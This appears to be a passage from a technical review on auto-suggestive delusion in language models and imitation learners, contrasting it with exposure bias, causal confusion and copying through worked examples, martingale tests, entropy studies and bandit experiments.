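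If the model keeps opening the wrong box, the glimpses must be accurate about 93% of the time to outweigh its own choices in the long run. Swamy and colleagues found similarly sharp thresholds in simulations of a related problem, where a small change in the reliability of the expert or the feedback could decide whether the learner ever recovered. Less reliable experts made recovery easier, because a choice is weaker evidence about θ when the expert often errs.

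For a language model, outside evidence means the user's messages, documents, search results and the output of programs it runs. A long, uninterrupted answer is therefore the least favourable case, because the model generates every new token itself.

How much false evidence accumulates also depends on how long θ stays the same. Swamy et al. and Vuorio et al. keep θ fixed throughout an episode. *Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding* (2025) treats both settings as special cases of a more general one, where θ can change during the episode. A writer's knowledge of a subject usually lasts for a whole text, but their mood may change partway through.

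### Why the records are not enough

A developer cannot work out the effect of an intervention from training records of a and o alone, however many there are, because different causal structures can produce the same records. Suppose both boxes held prizes and the person tossed a coin to choose which one to open. Half the records would still read "box 1, prize" and half "box 2, prize", but a box picked at random would now contain a prize with probability 1, and the model's certainty would be justified.

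Even records that included θ would not show whether θ causes a or a causes θ. Ortega and colleagues consider reversing the arrow between the two, so that opening a box puts the prize in it. The variables still match in every record, but choosing box 1 now sets θ to 1. Kaddour and colleagues make the same point about the sprinkler. Its diagram fits the data equally well with the arrows reversed, although slippery pavement would then be a cause of rain.

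Written text can report facts or create them. A news report describes facts that already exist. In a detective story, the narrator's words establish the facts, so once the narrator names the murderer, that person is the murderer. A model that writes fiction should treat its own sentences as settling what happened, which is why it would be wrong to tell a model never to draw conclusions from its own words.

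Knowing the causal structure may not be enough if the expert is no longer available. Ortega and colleagues consider a developer who has only recordings of the expert and wants to train a model on its own choices. As soon as the model chooses differently from the expert, the recording no longer shows what would have followed the model's choice. Switching to another recording that begins with the model's choice does not help, because the expert may have made that choice under a different θ. In prize-or-frog, every recording that begins with the expert choosing box 1 comes from an occasion when the prize was in box 1.

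Vuorio and colleagues prove that recordings can be enough under strong conditions. There must be infinitely many recordings, each infinitely long and with a fixed θ, and in each one the expert must take every possible action in every situation again and again. One can then estimate, separately for each recording, how the environment responds and what the expert tends to do. The learner gives more weight to recordings whose environments respond as its own has so far, and ignores whether the experts' choices match its own. The expert in prize-or-frog never opens the wrong box, so it breaks the conditions. Ordinary text breaks them too, since no writer keeps returning to the same prefix to try every continuation.

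A model must also distinguish its own words from other people's. Ortega and colleagues recommend treating an observed token, x, and one the model generated, do(x), as entirely different symbols. Three binary tokens have 2³ = 8 possible histories, but 4³ = 64 if each can be either an observation or an action, and the model has to learn what follows each history. The researchers' training method, counterfactual teaching, needs an expert who can respond to the model's own choices. They also warn that if a model's output ends up in a training corpus as ordinary text, learning from it will only confirm the model's delusions.

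### Learning from the wrong cue

Imitation learning has another fault that also involves confounding and is easy to mistake for delusion. The standard example comes from *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019). A network learns to drive from images that include the dashboard, where a light comes on whenever the driver brakes. It learns to brake only when the light is on. This fits the recordings well but fails on the road, where the light stays off until the network brakes. An identical network trained on images without the dashboard drives well, because it has to rely on the pedestrians to predict braking.

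De Haan and colleagues tested the idea by printing the previous move as a number on the screen of Atari games. In Pong, networks shown the number predicted an expert's moves on new recordings better than networks that were not, but they scored lower when they played. De Haan and colleagues also cite a driving-game experiment in which a network given the car's past positions predicted better on recordings than one without them, but drove little more than half as far and had nearly twice as many collisions.

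In the brake-light example, the images contain everything the driver reacted to, so a learner that picked the right cue could drive well from them. In prize-or-frog, the expert's reason is missing from the records. Inferring the prize from the choice is correct for every record and fails only when someone without the expert's knowledge chooses. Swamy et al. and Vuorio et al. both separate the two problems on these grounds.

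Either fault can make a learner repeat its last action. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) calls this the copycat problem and treats the previous action as a misleading cue. Swamy and colleagues call it latching and trace it to missing information. The remedy depends on the diagnosis. The copycat paper's remedy needs only recordings, which could work if the recordings contain the expert's reasons. Swamy and colleagues argue that preventing latching requires interaction with the environment. In the copycat experiments, the learner saw only part of the situation, so both faults may have been present.

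### Predictor-policy incoherence

Douglas and colleagues identify a related fault involving a model's future choices. It can arise when a model learns from players of mixed ability and then has to play like the winners. In their card game, a player chooses a diamond or a heart in each of three rounds. Three diamonds always win, any sequence that starts with a heart wins half the time, and all other sequences lose.

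Suppose the players in the training data chose at random. Of those who started with a diamond, a quarter played two more and won. Of those who started with a heart, half won. So one third of the winners started with a diamond and two thirds with a heart, and a model that imitates winners starts in the same proportions. This is a mistake, because every winner who started with a diamond played diamonds to the end, so the model would do the same after that start and always win.

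The hidden variable is the policy behind the later moves. The model chooses its first card as if a random player would finish the game, even though the model will finish it itself. Douglas and colleagues call this predictor-policy incoherence. It differs from a delusion in that the model's action wrongly changes its predictions about who will play next, rather than about an existing state of the world. As a result, the model avoids plans that need several good moves in a row. Predictor-policy incoherence is a poor explanation of drift, at least in the card game, because all the harm comes from the first choice and the later ones are faultless.

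## Where the accounts part: a perfect predictor, and tests of average belief

A perfect predictor is a language model that, after every prefix, gives each next token exactly the probability it has in human writing. By the chain rule, it also gives every whole text the right probability, so anything it generates is an exact draw from the distribution of human text. Even after a thousand tokens, its prefix is one that a person could have written, and such prefixes come up as often as they do in human writing. The model has no errors to compound, so its exposure bias is zero.

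Auto-suggestive delusion would persist even in a perfect predictor. Such a model would rarely get the author of a well-known paper wrong, but it could not learn from training what a particular snack bar serves today. Suppose that 30% of snack bars serve cheeseburgers and the other 70% serve tacos. Staff have read the menu, so in recorded conversations 30% of them correctly answer "cheeseburgers". A perfect predictor that answers customers without seeing the menu also says "cheeseburgers" 30% of the time, but it does so regardless of what the bar serves. It is therefore wrong in 70% of the cases where it says "cheeseburgers" and 30% of those where it says "tacos", or 42% overall.

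A reader who had only the questions and answers could not find this fault, because the model's answers have the same distribution as the staff's. It shows up when the model gets a response from something with information outside the text, such as a customer who can see the menu or a program that checks the stock. The conversations then stop following the human distribution, because customers could correct this model in 42% of conversations, whereas staff are hardly ever wrong about their own menu. A delusion can therefore lead to exposure bias, since training text seldom includes such corrections and a real model has had little practice with them.

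Ortega and colleagues draw the same contrast when they compare their counterfactual teaching with DAgger, which also relies on an expert's responses to the learner's own choices. DAgger is meant for learners that predict badly in unfamiliar situations, and its advantage over plain imitation shrinks as the learner's predictions become exact. They write that the bias from hidden variables remains "no matter how expressive the agent model is" and regardless of the amount of data. More transcripts from snack bars would only make the estimate of the 30% more precise. A better model can still reduce the delusion indirectly if it uses clues to the menu that a weaker model doesn't, such as the name of the bar.

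### Two authors

A smaller example makes it possible to calculate what each explanation does to a model's beliefs, meaning the probabilities that its predictions imply for the hidden variable. Author A writes the token "a" 90% of the time and "b" otherwise. Author B writes "a" only 10% of the time. Before the first token, the probability of A is 0.6, so a perfect predictor writes "a" with probability

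0.6 · 0.9 + 0.4 · 0.1 = 0.58.

Its belief in A after one token is then

P(A | a) = 0.54 / 0.58 ≈ 0.93

P(A | b) = 0.06 / 0.42 ≈ 0.14

Neither author wrote the token, so it is not evidence and the belief should have stayed at 0.6. After ten tokens, the belief in A is above 99% or below 1% in about 99 runs out of 100, and each of those runs reads like the work of one author. Averaged over many runs, however, the belief has not moved:

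0.58 · 0.93 + 0.42 · 0.14 ≈ 0.60

This holds for any hidden variable θ and any sampled text x, since

Σ P(x) · P(θ | x) = Σ P(θ, x) = P(θ),

where the sums run over all possible texts. Statisticians call it the martingale property. Delusion alone can make single runs lock in, but it never moves the average.

Treating the tokens as interventions would keep the belief at 0.6 in every run. But each token would then be "a" with probability 0.58, and neither author would write a long text with 58% a's. The updating that produces the delusion also keeps the style consistent in an uninterrupted text.

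Prediction errors can move the average belief in A. Suppose the model updates correctly after "a", but after "b" its belief in A is 0.30 instead of 0.14. The average then rises to about 0.67. Sampling settings can have almost the same effect on a perfect model. A temperature of 0.5 squares the two token probabilities and rescales them, so "a" comes up 66% of the time instead of 58%. The model still updates correctly after each token, but the average belief in A rises to about 0.66. With greedy decoding, the model always writes "a", and the belief goes to 0.93 in every run. To rule out sampling settings as the cause, an experimenter has to sample at temperature 1 without excluding any tokens.

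A model's average belief can stay steady even if the model predicts badly, because the martingale property only requires its beliefs to be consistent with each other on average. A model that ignored its own tokens and held a belief of 0.6 throughout would pass the test. So would a model that wrongly started at 0.8 and updated correctly from there.

### Coin flips

Every autoregressive model satisfies one version of the property automatically. Its probability for the hundredth token is, by definition, an average over all the ways it might fill in the tokens before it. A useful test therefore needs data in which the next item and a much later one should have the same probabilities. Coin flips are like this because their order carries no information. Statisticians call such data exchangeable, and a theorem of Bruno de Finetti shows that exchangeable data always behave as if they came from a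 hidden variable (here the coin's bias), with each item drawn independently once that variable is fixed. For a list z₁, z₂, … of this kind, a coherent predictor satisfies

P(zₙ₊₁ = v | z₁, …, zₙ) = P(zₙ₊ₖ = v | z₁, …, zₙ)

for every value v and every distance k.

Suppose a perfect Bayesian predictor starts out considering every possible bias of a coin equally likely, then sees 15 heads in 50 flips. Its probability of heads on the next flip is 16/52, or 31%. If it continues the list by sampling from its own predictions, each head it generates raises its probability for another. About two thirds of runs settle at a rate of heads between 24% and 37%, and the rest settle further out, although the real coin has not changed. The average over runs stays at 31%.

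Aswadi, Ma and Wei (2026), in *What does a Bayes-filtered transformer believe?*, found this behaviour in a small transformer, the type of network used in current language models. They trained it on lists of flips from coins with randomly chosen biases, then gave it 32 flips, five of them heads, and had it continue the list many times. The share of heads in the completed lists varied between runs, and its distribution closely matched the exact Bayesian probabilities for the coin's bias, which centre on 18%. The researchers use this spread to estimate a network's uncertainty. The method worked less well when a network trained on regression problems got prompts unlike its training data. Its runs then matched neither of two Bayesian models, and the researchers could not tell whether the network's predictions or their method caused the mismatch.

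Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024) were the first to test the property on large language models, in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?* They imagine a drug company that has results for 50 of the 100 patients in a trial and asks a language model to fill in the rest. Since the order of patients doesn't matter, the forecast for patient 100 should on average equal the forecast for patient 51. If it does not, the model has produced apparent knowledge by querying itself, which Falck and colleagues call an introspective hallucination.

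In their prompts, Falck and colleagues named the type of distribution, stated that the draws were independent, and listed the data. The data were coin flips with a 30%, 50% or 70% chance of heads, numbers from a bell curve, or short texts recording whether invented patients had a symptom and a disease. The models continued each list up to 200 times. The researchers used one statistic to compare the first half of the continuations with the second half, and another to check whether a generated value predicted the direction of later changes. They calculated the same statistics for an exact Bayesian model to see how much variation to expect from chance.

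With 50 coin flips given and 25 generated, most models stayed within the expected range, and GPT-4 was the main exception. More models fell outside the range when they generated 100 flips. On the bell-curve data, every model except GPT-3.5 clearly failed within 50 numbers in the main setting, and GPT-3.5 deviated in other settings. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 also failed on the patient texts. Falck and colleagues concluded that the models were not learning from their prompts in a Bayesian way. All of these models are now several generations old, so the results are weak evidence about current ones.

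The average moved in these experiments, which delusion alone cannot explain, but the experiments do not show that exposure bias was the cause. Falck and colleagues made sure that the models could not tell generated data from given data. GPT-4's chat interface labels each speaker, so they pasted each value GPT-4 generated back into the user's message. A list of coin flips also looks much the same whoever produced it, so the prefixes were hardly unfamiliar. The models may have predicted badly from any long list, and to check this an experimenter would need to give them real lists of the same length. Falck and colleagues also suggest that the model may have a small chance of departing from the pattern at each step. The risk would then grow with length, as in LeCun's formula, so a 1% chance per step would affect 22% of runs of 25 steps but 63% of runs of 100. They removed outlying runs before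 calculating their statistics so that such departures would not decide the result.

### Answering the same question repeatedly

*From Drift to Coherence* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) moved the test from invented data to ordinary multiple-choice questions. Two open models, Llama-3.1-8B and OLMo-3-7B, answered one question many times in a row, with all the earlier answers left in the prefix. At each step, the researchers read the probability of every option directly from the model. On a commonsense question, Llama's average belief drifted for about five answers and then held steady. Most of the early drift disappeared when the prompt included five answers that the model had given independently. Training the models to match their early predictions to their later ones also reduced the drift.

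If errors were compounding, the drift should have grown with the number of answers, so the early drift probably has another cause. It may come from the prompt, which asked for an unusual series of answers and showed a sample such as C, A, C, C, A, A. Kim and colleagues regard the steady state as the model's true belief, yet the average can settle on beliefs worse than the model's direct answers. On the commonsense questions, Llama's series without the five independent answers favoured the right option only 50% of the time, compared with 78% when the researchers asked the question directly. Kim and colleagues call the martingale property necessary but not sufficient, since removing the drift did not always make the models' probabilities more accurate.

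A similar early drift occurs in prior-fitted networks, which learn to make Bayesian predictions by training on artificial datasets. According to *Position* (2025), the spread of their predictions narrows slightly over the first few self-generated values and then holds steady.

These tests are possible because the order of coin flips, or of answers to one question, carries no information. Word order does carry information, so the last word of a detective story should not have the same probabilities as the first, and a change in a model's predictions there is not a sign of error. Exchangeable data can show whether a model updates coherently when the correct result is known, but not how far an essay will drift, because a list of heads and tails never becomes incoherent or commits its writer to a false claim. Aswadi and colleagues say it is unknown whether even their own method carries over to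 large language models.

### Entropy in ordinary prose

In prose, the average loss per token can be compared between human text and the model's own text without assuming that order is irrelevant. On human text this average is the teacher-forcing loss, and on text the model generates it is the entropy. For a perfect predictor, the two must be equal at every position. If they differ when the temperature is 1, the model has made prediction errors, and delusion alone cannot explain the difference.

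*On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models* (Cao, Valiant and Liang, 2025) compared loss and entropy in models with up to 72 billion parameters. Most were base models, which have not had the later training that turns a model into an assistant. Each model continued the opening of a Wikipedia passage, a story or a solution to a programming problem for up to 1,024 tokens. The loss on the human continuations stayed level or fell slightly as the text went on. The entropy of the models' own continuations rose above it, and the gap widened with length.

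Cao and colleagues cite an earlier bound on this gap. For a model whose distance from human text is ε, the gap at token t can be as large as

ε + √(εt).

With ε = 0.0001, the bound is about 0.01 at the first token and 0.32 at the thousandth. *Entropy-Aligned Decoding of LMs for Better Writing and Reasoning* (2026) likewise shows that the mismatch can grow without limit even when the model's error is very small. With no error, the bound is zero at any length.

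Larger models had almost the same problem in prose. Cao and colleagues fitted the gap as a power of model size and found an exponent of about −0.05 for encyclopedia passages and stories, and −0.3 for code. At these rates, a model 100 times as large would have a gap only 21% smaller in prose but 75% smaller in code. They propose a form of exposure bias as the explanation. Every training set contains items that occur only once, and a model that generates one of them has had too little training in continuing from it. Word frequencies in prose have such a long tail that more data keeps adding new rare items, while the tail in code is shorter.

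In prose, the entropy gap barely shrinks with model size, although delusion cannot cause it. This complicates the argument that drift in larger models is evidence for delusion. Inference about the hidden author may still widen the gap. Once the model's own error puts a strange word in the prefix, that word is evidence for a writer of strange text. Such a writer is harder to predict, so a reasonable inference from the error would raise entropy.

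The result applies mainly to base models at temperature 1. Lower temperatures and assistant training both reduced entropy but raised the loss on human text. In the largest assistant models, entropy was too low rather than too high.

### Reasoning towards the first answer

Another way to test prose is to score how strongly it supports a claim at each stage. He, Shirado and colleagues (2025), in *Martingale Score*, had six models reason about future events, opinions from the internet forum r/ChangeMyView, and whether a conference would accept a paper. GPT-4o read the reasoning and gave the expressed belief at each stage a number between 0 and 1. The researchers then fitted a straight line,

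change in belief = M · earlier belief + constant.

A coherent reasoner should have a slope M of zero, because if its present beliefs predicted which way they would move, it should already have moved them. A positive M means that beliefs tend to move further in the direction they already lean. If M is 0.1, a belief that starts at 0.8 will on average rise by 0.05 more in one step than one that starts at 0.3.

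When the models reasoned step by step on their own, M was positive in 51 of 54 combinations of model, subject and instructions. It averaged 0.037 for forecasts, 0.086 for paper decisions and 0.103 for the forum opinions. Asking the models to think critically barely lowered the overall average, from 0.075 with no instruction to 0.072. In forecasting, higher values of M went with less accurate predictions.

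If a model updates correctly on its own sampled words, M is zero, even when individual runs settle firmly on one conclusion. The positive M must therefore have a cause other than delusion, in which a model gradually talks itself into its first impression. Prediction errors, sampling settings or ordinary habits of writing could each produce it. People often open an argument neutrally and save their conclusion for the end. A model that follows this habit may have a fixed conclusion from the start, while the belief a reader sees grows stronger in a predictable direction. He and colleagues measured the beliefs expressed in the text, not the model's internal probabilities.

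Scoring errors also affect M. If the judge scores an earlier belief too high, the next change will look too low, so even a perfectly rational reasoner tends to get a negative M. For example, if beliefs vary by 0.3 around their average and independent scoring errors by 0.1, M would be about −0.1. Independent scoring errors therefore cannot explain the positive results of He and colleagues, and may have made them look smaller than they were. *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* (Akke, Yang and colleagues, 2026) corrects for this bias.

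Akke and colleagues also tested models that kept receiving outside evidence. Five newer models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, chose chemical and biological experiments over ten rounds and saw real measurements after each one. The corrected M was negative at every step, and the models changed their beliefs too much in response to new data. A strong delusion would have had the opposite effect, with the models' earlier conclusions outweighing the evidence.

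Akke and colleagues describe this as overreaction, but real data can produce the same pattern in a coherent reasoner that starts from a wrong belief. For example, the model that puts 0.8 on author A when the true share is 0.6 updates correctly, yet its average belief falls to 0.69 after it reads one token of human text. In the experiments, beliefs moved about three times as much after the first measurements as after later ones, which would fit the correction of a wrong starting belief.

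### Observations that separate the accounts

The table shows what each explanation predicts if it acts alone and the model samples at temperature 1. Two of the predictions for delusion depend on further conditions. Changing who a text comes from matters only if the model has learned that different writers know different things. Data without an author can still have a hidden variable. Weather records, for example, depend on conditions that nobody measured, and a model could wrongly infer these from its own forecasts.

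| Observation | Exposure bias alone | Auto-suggestive delusion alone |
|---|---|---|
| A better model | Drift shrinks towards zero | Drift stays, unless the model finds more clues to the hidden variable |
| The prompt reveals the hidden variable | Errors still compound | Drift disappears |
| More outside evidence | Helps if it makes the prefix more familiar | Helps if it outweighs the model's own words |
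| Same text, different attribution | Little change | The text counts for more if its supposed writer would know the facts |
| Average belief over many runs | Can move | Stays the same, while single runs lock in |
| Data with no author | Errors compound as they do in text | No drift if the data include every relevant cause |

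## Simulations in which the hidden variable is known

Nobody can list everything the writer of an ordinary text knew, so it is hard to work out what a model should believe after generating text of its own. In a simulation, the researcher chooses the hidden variable and can calculate the correct belief at every step. The researcher can also rule out exposure bias by using a learner that makes no prediction errors.

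### A bandit with five arms

In a bandit problem, a player repeatedly chooses among several arms that pay out with different, unknown probabilities. Ortega and colleagues built a bandit with five arms. The best arm, whose identity is the hidden variable θ, pays out 75% of the time, and each of the others pays out 25% of the time. An expert who knows θ pulls the best arm 60% of the time and each other arm 10%. The learner must imitate this expert without knowing θ. It calculates its choices from the exact probabilities and uses no training data, so it makes no prediction errors.

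At the start, each arm has a probability of 0.20 of being the best. Suppose the learner pulls arm 3 and gets nothing. A missing reward is three times as likely from a bad arm as from the best one (0.75 against 0.25), so it counts three to one against arm 3. But if the learner treats the pull as the expert's, the pull counts six to one in favour (0.6 against 0.1). The belief that arm 3 is the best becomes

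conditioning: 0.2 · 0.6 · 0.25 / (0.2 · 0.6 · 0.25 + 0.8 · 0.1 · 0.75) = 0.03 / 0.09 ≈ 0.33

intervening: 0.2 · 0.25 / (0.2 · 0.25 + 0.8 · 0.75) = 0.05 / 0.65 ≈ 0.08

The same calculation for other outcomes gives:

| Pulls of arm 3 so far | Belief in arm 3, conditioning | Belief in arm 3, intervening |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| One, unrewarded | 0.33 | 0.08 |
| Two, both unrewarded | 0.50 | 0.03 |
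| One, rewarded | 0.82 | 0.43 |

A learner that conditions on its own pulls becomes more confident in an arm each time it pulls that arm, whether or not the pull is rewarded. If its belief in an arm is p, it pulls that arm next with probability 0.1 + 0.5p. After two unrewarded pulls of that arm, this probability rises from 20% to 35%. If the learner instead treats its pulls as interventions, the probability falls from 20% to 11%.

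More rounds do not correct the mistake, because the learner's own pulls reinforce it. Once the learner is nearly certain of a wrong arm, its pulls multiply the odds it gives that arm over the best one by about 2.4 per round (a geometric average), while the rewards divide those odds by only about 1.5.

Ortega and colleagues show three runs of 20 rounds for each method. Of the three learners that conditioned on their pulls, one settled on the best arm and two on wrong ones. One of these two pulled arm 3 in 19 of the 20 rounds, although it got only five rewards. The three learners that treated their pulls as interventions tried more arms early. In the last five rounds, 14 of their 15 combined pulls were of the best arm.

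The arithmetic is better evidence than the printed runs. Six runs are too few to estimate how often a learner gets stuck, and the conditioning runs are more repetitive than they should be under the stated probabilities. Even a learner certain of an arm should pull it only 60% of the time, as the expert does, so 18 identical pulls in a row should occur less than once in 5,000 attempts.

The delusion does not depend on a gap in training coverage. The expert sometimes pulls each arm and any pull can fail, so even a learner that had to estimate the probabilities from records would eventually see every history. A long losing streak on arm 3 would be rare in those records, but arm 3 would usually be the best arm when one occurred, because the expert seldom keeps returning to a bad arm.

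### Which learners recover

Swamy and colleagues used the same kind of bandit but varied how often the expert chose the right arm and how often the feedback was wrong. They ran 100 trials of 2,000 rounds for each setting. When feedback was too weak to outweigh the learner's own choices, a learner that conditioned on those choices picked its first arm at random and kept pulling it, so it chose correctly in about one trial in five. A learner that didn't condition on its own choices matched the expert in every setting where the feedback carried any information. Both learners saw the full history and used the same rule for turning beliefs into choices, so they differed only in whether they counted their own choices as evidence.

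They also proved a more general result about learners that do not calculate beliefs explicitly. It applies when the feedback eventually reveals the hidden variable, so that a learner with a long enough history could act as the expert does. If training takes place on the learner's own sequences, the average shortfall per step in the long run is at most

H · ε∞,

where ε∞ is the error that remains late in the sequence and H is the cost of recovering from one mistake. If training uses only the expert's sequences, the corresponding bound is the sum of all errors from the first step on,

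ε₁ + ε₂ + ε₃ + …

Early errors are unavoidable when the learner does not yet know θ. A learner trained on its own sequences can recover from them, but on some problems they permanently lower the average performance of a learner trained on recordings.

To test this on trained networks, Swamy and colleagues had a simulated robot run at a target speed that changed from one attempt to the next. The expert knew the target, but the learner saw only whether it was running too fast or too slowly. In principle, a few steps of history should help the learner find the right speed. But networks trained by behaviour cloning did worse when they saw the last five steps than when they saw only the current one. Networks trained with DAgger, in which the expert corrects the learner's own attempts, did not get sharply worse when given the history, and eventually predicted the expert's actions better with it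 than without it.

Unlike the bandit, the robot experiment doesn't isolate delusion. Its networks made prediction errors, so exposure bias could also have hurt their performance. They may also have relied on the previous action, which is a misleading cue.

### The padlock

Douglas and colleagues looked for delusion in a small transformer trained on an expert's games. In each game, the player opens a padlock by setting 15 switches to a secret code. The switches start in random positions, and the player flips one per turn until the padlock opens. Ten bits of the code are the same in every game, and the other five are set at random for each game. The expert knows the code and so never needs more than 15 flips. The transformer sees the starting positions, the flips and a token for the padlock opening, but not the code.

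The transformer can at best learn the ten fixed bits and guess the rest. In the experts' games, though, the padlock always opens once the expert has flipped every switch that was wrong. So after making its own guesses, the transformer should predict success with high confidence, which would be justified if an expert had made the choices.

Douglas and colleagues explain their measure of delusion with a smaller padlock that has three fixed bits and three unknown ones. Suppose the unknown switches start at 000 and the model flips them one after another. This tries only four of the eight combinations (000, 100, 110 and 111), yet the model predicts with almost 100% probability that the padlock will now open. The measure compares this prediction with the correct probabilities using the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

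D = Σ P(o) · ln(P(o) / P*(o)),

where P(o) is the probability that the model gives to an outcome o and P*(o) is the correct one. D is zero when the two agree. For a single yes-or-no event, a model that was certain of something with a true probability of one quarter would score ln 4, or 1.386.

On the 15-switch padlock, the model trained on experts scored 1.386. The researchers then recorded the model's own games, labeled the failed ones as failures, and continued training it on these recordings. The score fell to 0.177, but the share of games in which the model opened the padlock barely changed, from 16.3% to 17.1%. A third model, trained only on random play, succeeded in 0.05% of games. That is the rate expected of a player who knows none of the code and flips each switch once, passing through 16 of the 32,768 combinations.

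The unchanged success rate shows that the training removed a false belief about the outcome without supplying the missing information. A player who flips each of the five unknown switches at most once tries at most six of their 32 combinations, so they can open the padlock in at most 19% of games. Both models came close to that limit, which suggests the retrained model still played like an expert and did not search the remaining combinations. Its more accurate predictions should have given it a reason to keep trying, but they hardly affected its play. Counting only opened padlocks would therefore have missed the delusion almost entirely.

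Unfamiliar prefixes probably don't cause the false confidence. Just after the model flips 000 to 111, its prefix is one that an expert would produce if the code ended in 111. The prefix becomes unfamiliar only when the padlock stays shut, because no expert's game continues past that point. Exposure bias could make the model's later moves worse, after the delusion has already begun.

To make the model play to win, the researchers set a token at the start of the game that marks the outcome as a success. Ortega and colleagues point out that choosing a goal is itself an action, so conditioning on the goal can also give false information about a hidden variable. Some of the confidence that remained after retraining may come from this token.

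These simulations have strong hidden variables by design. In the bandit, one pull by the expert multiplies the odds on an arm by six. The corresponding factor for a sentence by a human writer is unknown and must depend on how much the writer knew and how much the earlier text already reveals. A language model may also have learned to treat its own turns differently from other people's. Whether models trained on human text behave like the deluded learners is therefore a separate question, and bandit games are one way to study it.

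### Language models playing bandits

In a bandit task, delusion should make a player more likely to repeat a choice that has just failed. Repeating a choice that has earned high rewards is not a sign of delusion, since the rewards alone could explain it.

Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Greedy Agents*, tested whether three sizes of Google's Gemma 2 repeat poor choices. They gave the models histories of a ten-armed bandit in which the first few pulls were random and the last one was then repeated up to 100 times. A model showed what they call frequency bias if it chose the most frequent arm even though another had given better rewards. The model with 2 billion parameters did so 96% of the time, and the one with 27 billion did so 14% of the time. As the repetitions increased, the small model became more certain of the repeated arm and the large one less certain.

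The larger model had a different weakness. When it chose the arms itself and reasoned in writing, it tried an average of only 6.5 of the ten arms in 50 rounds, then stayed with the best it had found. Schmied and colleagues call this greediness. A greedy model can leave a better arm untried, but its choices still depend on the rewards it has received.

The fall from 96% to 14% could mean that larger models make better use of the rewards in the histories, which gives them more evidence about θ, or equally that they copy less. It is therefore not clear evidence against delusion, even though delusion should persist in better predictors. Schmied and colleagues suspect that frequency bias comes from learning by imitation and compare it to the copycat problem. After they trained the small model with reinforcement learning on its own play, its frequency bias fell from 70% to 35% with up to ten repetitions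 but stayed high with many more.

In *Rigidity in LLM Bandits with Implications for Human-AI Dyads*, Wang, Ward and Zhang (2026) let larger models produce the whole history themselves. DeepSeek, GPT-4.1 and Gemini-2.5 each played 200 games of 100 rounds with two arms that each gave a reward 25% of the time. The models had to answer with a single letter, without reasoning. At temperature 0, DeepSeek and Gemini switched arms after only 3% of unrewarded pulls and GPT-4.1 after 9%. In 90% to 97% of games, one arm received at least 80% of the pulls. Even at temperature 2, DeepSeek stayed with its arm after about 85% of unrewarded pulls.

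This looks like the stuck learner in Swamy and colleagues' bandit, but here no other arm was better, so the models lost no reward by staying. In a second condition, one arm gave a reward 75% of the time, and the models chose it in at least 95% of rounds at temperature 0. But they also tended to choose that arm in the first round, so the experiment doesn't show whether they would have left a bad first choice.

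Wang and colleagues explain the repetition by slow learning and almost deterministic choice. In their fitted model, each arm has a value that starts at 0 and moves a fraction of the way towards each new reward. A second number, which they capped at 5, sets how strongly the player favours the arm with the higher value, and the fits put it almost exactly at the cap. But an arm that pays out a quarter of the time has a value near 0.25, and a player at the cap would choose it over an untried arm only about 78% of the time. Something else probably contributed to the repetition, possibly a direct effect of earlier choices, which the model leaves out and which Wang and colleagues suggest adding.

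Other studies found much less repetition when models could reason before they answered. Austin, Suleman and Cheung (2026), in *Semantic Bandits*, gave three models a three-armed bandit. When the arms had meaningless names such as "f4tjo5", the models mostly explored about as much as UCB, a standard algorithm that favours arms with high average rewards or few trials. They got stuck when the names were misleading. With the worst arm labelled "Highest" and the best "Lowest", Qwen3-32B lost 79% of the reward it could have lost, compared with 16% under meaningless names and 15% for UCB.

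In this case, the models stayed with a bad arm because the meaning of its name had biased them before they made any choices of their own. But the good results with meaningless names are only weak evidence against delusion. The prompt summarised the history as average rewards, so the models had no list of past choices to learn from or copy. In the games behind these percentages, each arm also gave the same reward every time, so one pull was enough to learn its value. Delusion should do little harm when the outside evidence is this strong.

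Guiomar, Torre and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning under uncertainty in humans and language models*, tried to separate beliefs from a habit of repeating. In their task, one of four buttons lights up red 90% of the time and the others 50%. The player presses buttons for 2 to 15 rounds and then has to name the 90% button. Random buttons are unavailable in each round, so a player that always presses its favourite sometimes has to choose another. The researchers fitted a behavioural model with a separate term for inertia, a preference for the last button pressed regardless of the evidence. Inertia was largest in several of the weakest language models and tended to fall when the language models reasoned at length.

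The inertia term resembles delusion because a past choice adds to a button's score. But it covers only the latest press and doesn't affect the final answer. A deluded player would add up evidence from all its presses and be more likely to name the button it had pressed most often. Repetition alone is weak evidence of delusion in this game, since the best strategy is to keep pressing the available button that is most likely to be the special one.

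### Copying and fixed preferences

Plain copying could produce the same behaviour as delusion. A transformer can assign a string higher probability because it has already appeared, without inferring who wrote it or what they knew.

Evidence for copying comes from models that use software tools. In *Feedback That Backfires*, Gumaan (2026) tested six small models, with between 135 million and 1.7 billion parameters, on calls that fail and return an error message. Averaged over the items, the probability of making the same call again, out of four candidates, rose from 0.06 before the failure to 0.54 after it. Replacing the error message with a neutral acknowledgement that did not reveal whether the call had worked produced 83% of the full effect. The content of the error message raised the probability slightly for tool calls and lowered it slightly when the models had to repair programs.

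Gumaan attributes the 83% to copying, but this test cannot distinguish copying from delusion. With a neutral acknowledgement, the call is still in the transcript, where the model could take it as evidence that someone competent thought it was right. In a more informative experiment, Gumaan replaced the exact call with a short description of the failure, which removed 76% of the effect. The description still conveyed what had been tried and why it failed, so the exact wording mattered more than knowing that someone had made that choice. This favours copying, at least in very small models.

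Copying is not automatic in larger models, however. *Do Language Models Mix?* (2026) asked six models to make ten choices in a row between two actions with prescribed probabilities. When the actions were supposed to be equally likely and the models could see their earlier choices, five of the six alternated, switching in 80% to 99% of consecutive decisions, compared with 50% for a fair coin. All 48 of Gemma 4's sequences contained exactly five of each action. A general tendency to copy would have led the models to repeat their earlier choices. Delusion would not have, because the prompt gave the probabilities and left no hidden variable to infer.

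The sixth model, Nemotron, shows why such experiments need a control without the history. It chose the same action 65% of the time when it could see its earlier choices and 88% of the time when it could not. Its repetition came from a fixed preference, which the history weakened, but without the control it might have looked like copying or delusion. Similarly, Gumaan found that exact repeats became 2.6 times as common when the software deleted a failed call and let the model try again, because this returned the model to the situation that had produced the call.

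A bandit experiment could separate copying from delusion by changing what the players in the training records knew. One network would train on records of players who know the best arm, and an identical network would train on records of players who choose at random. Both networks should show a general habit of copying, but only the first should show delusion, because a random player's choice carries no information about θ.

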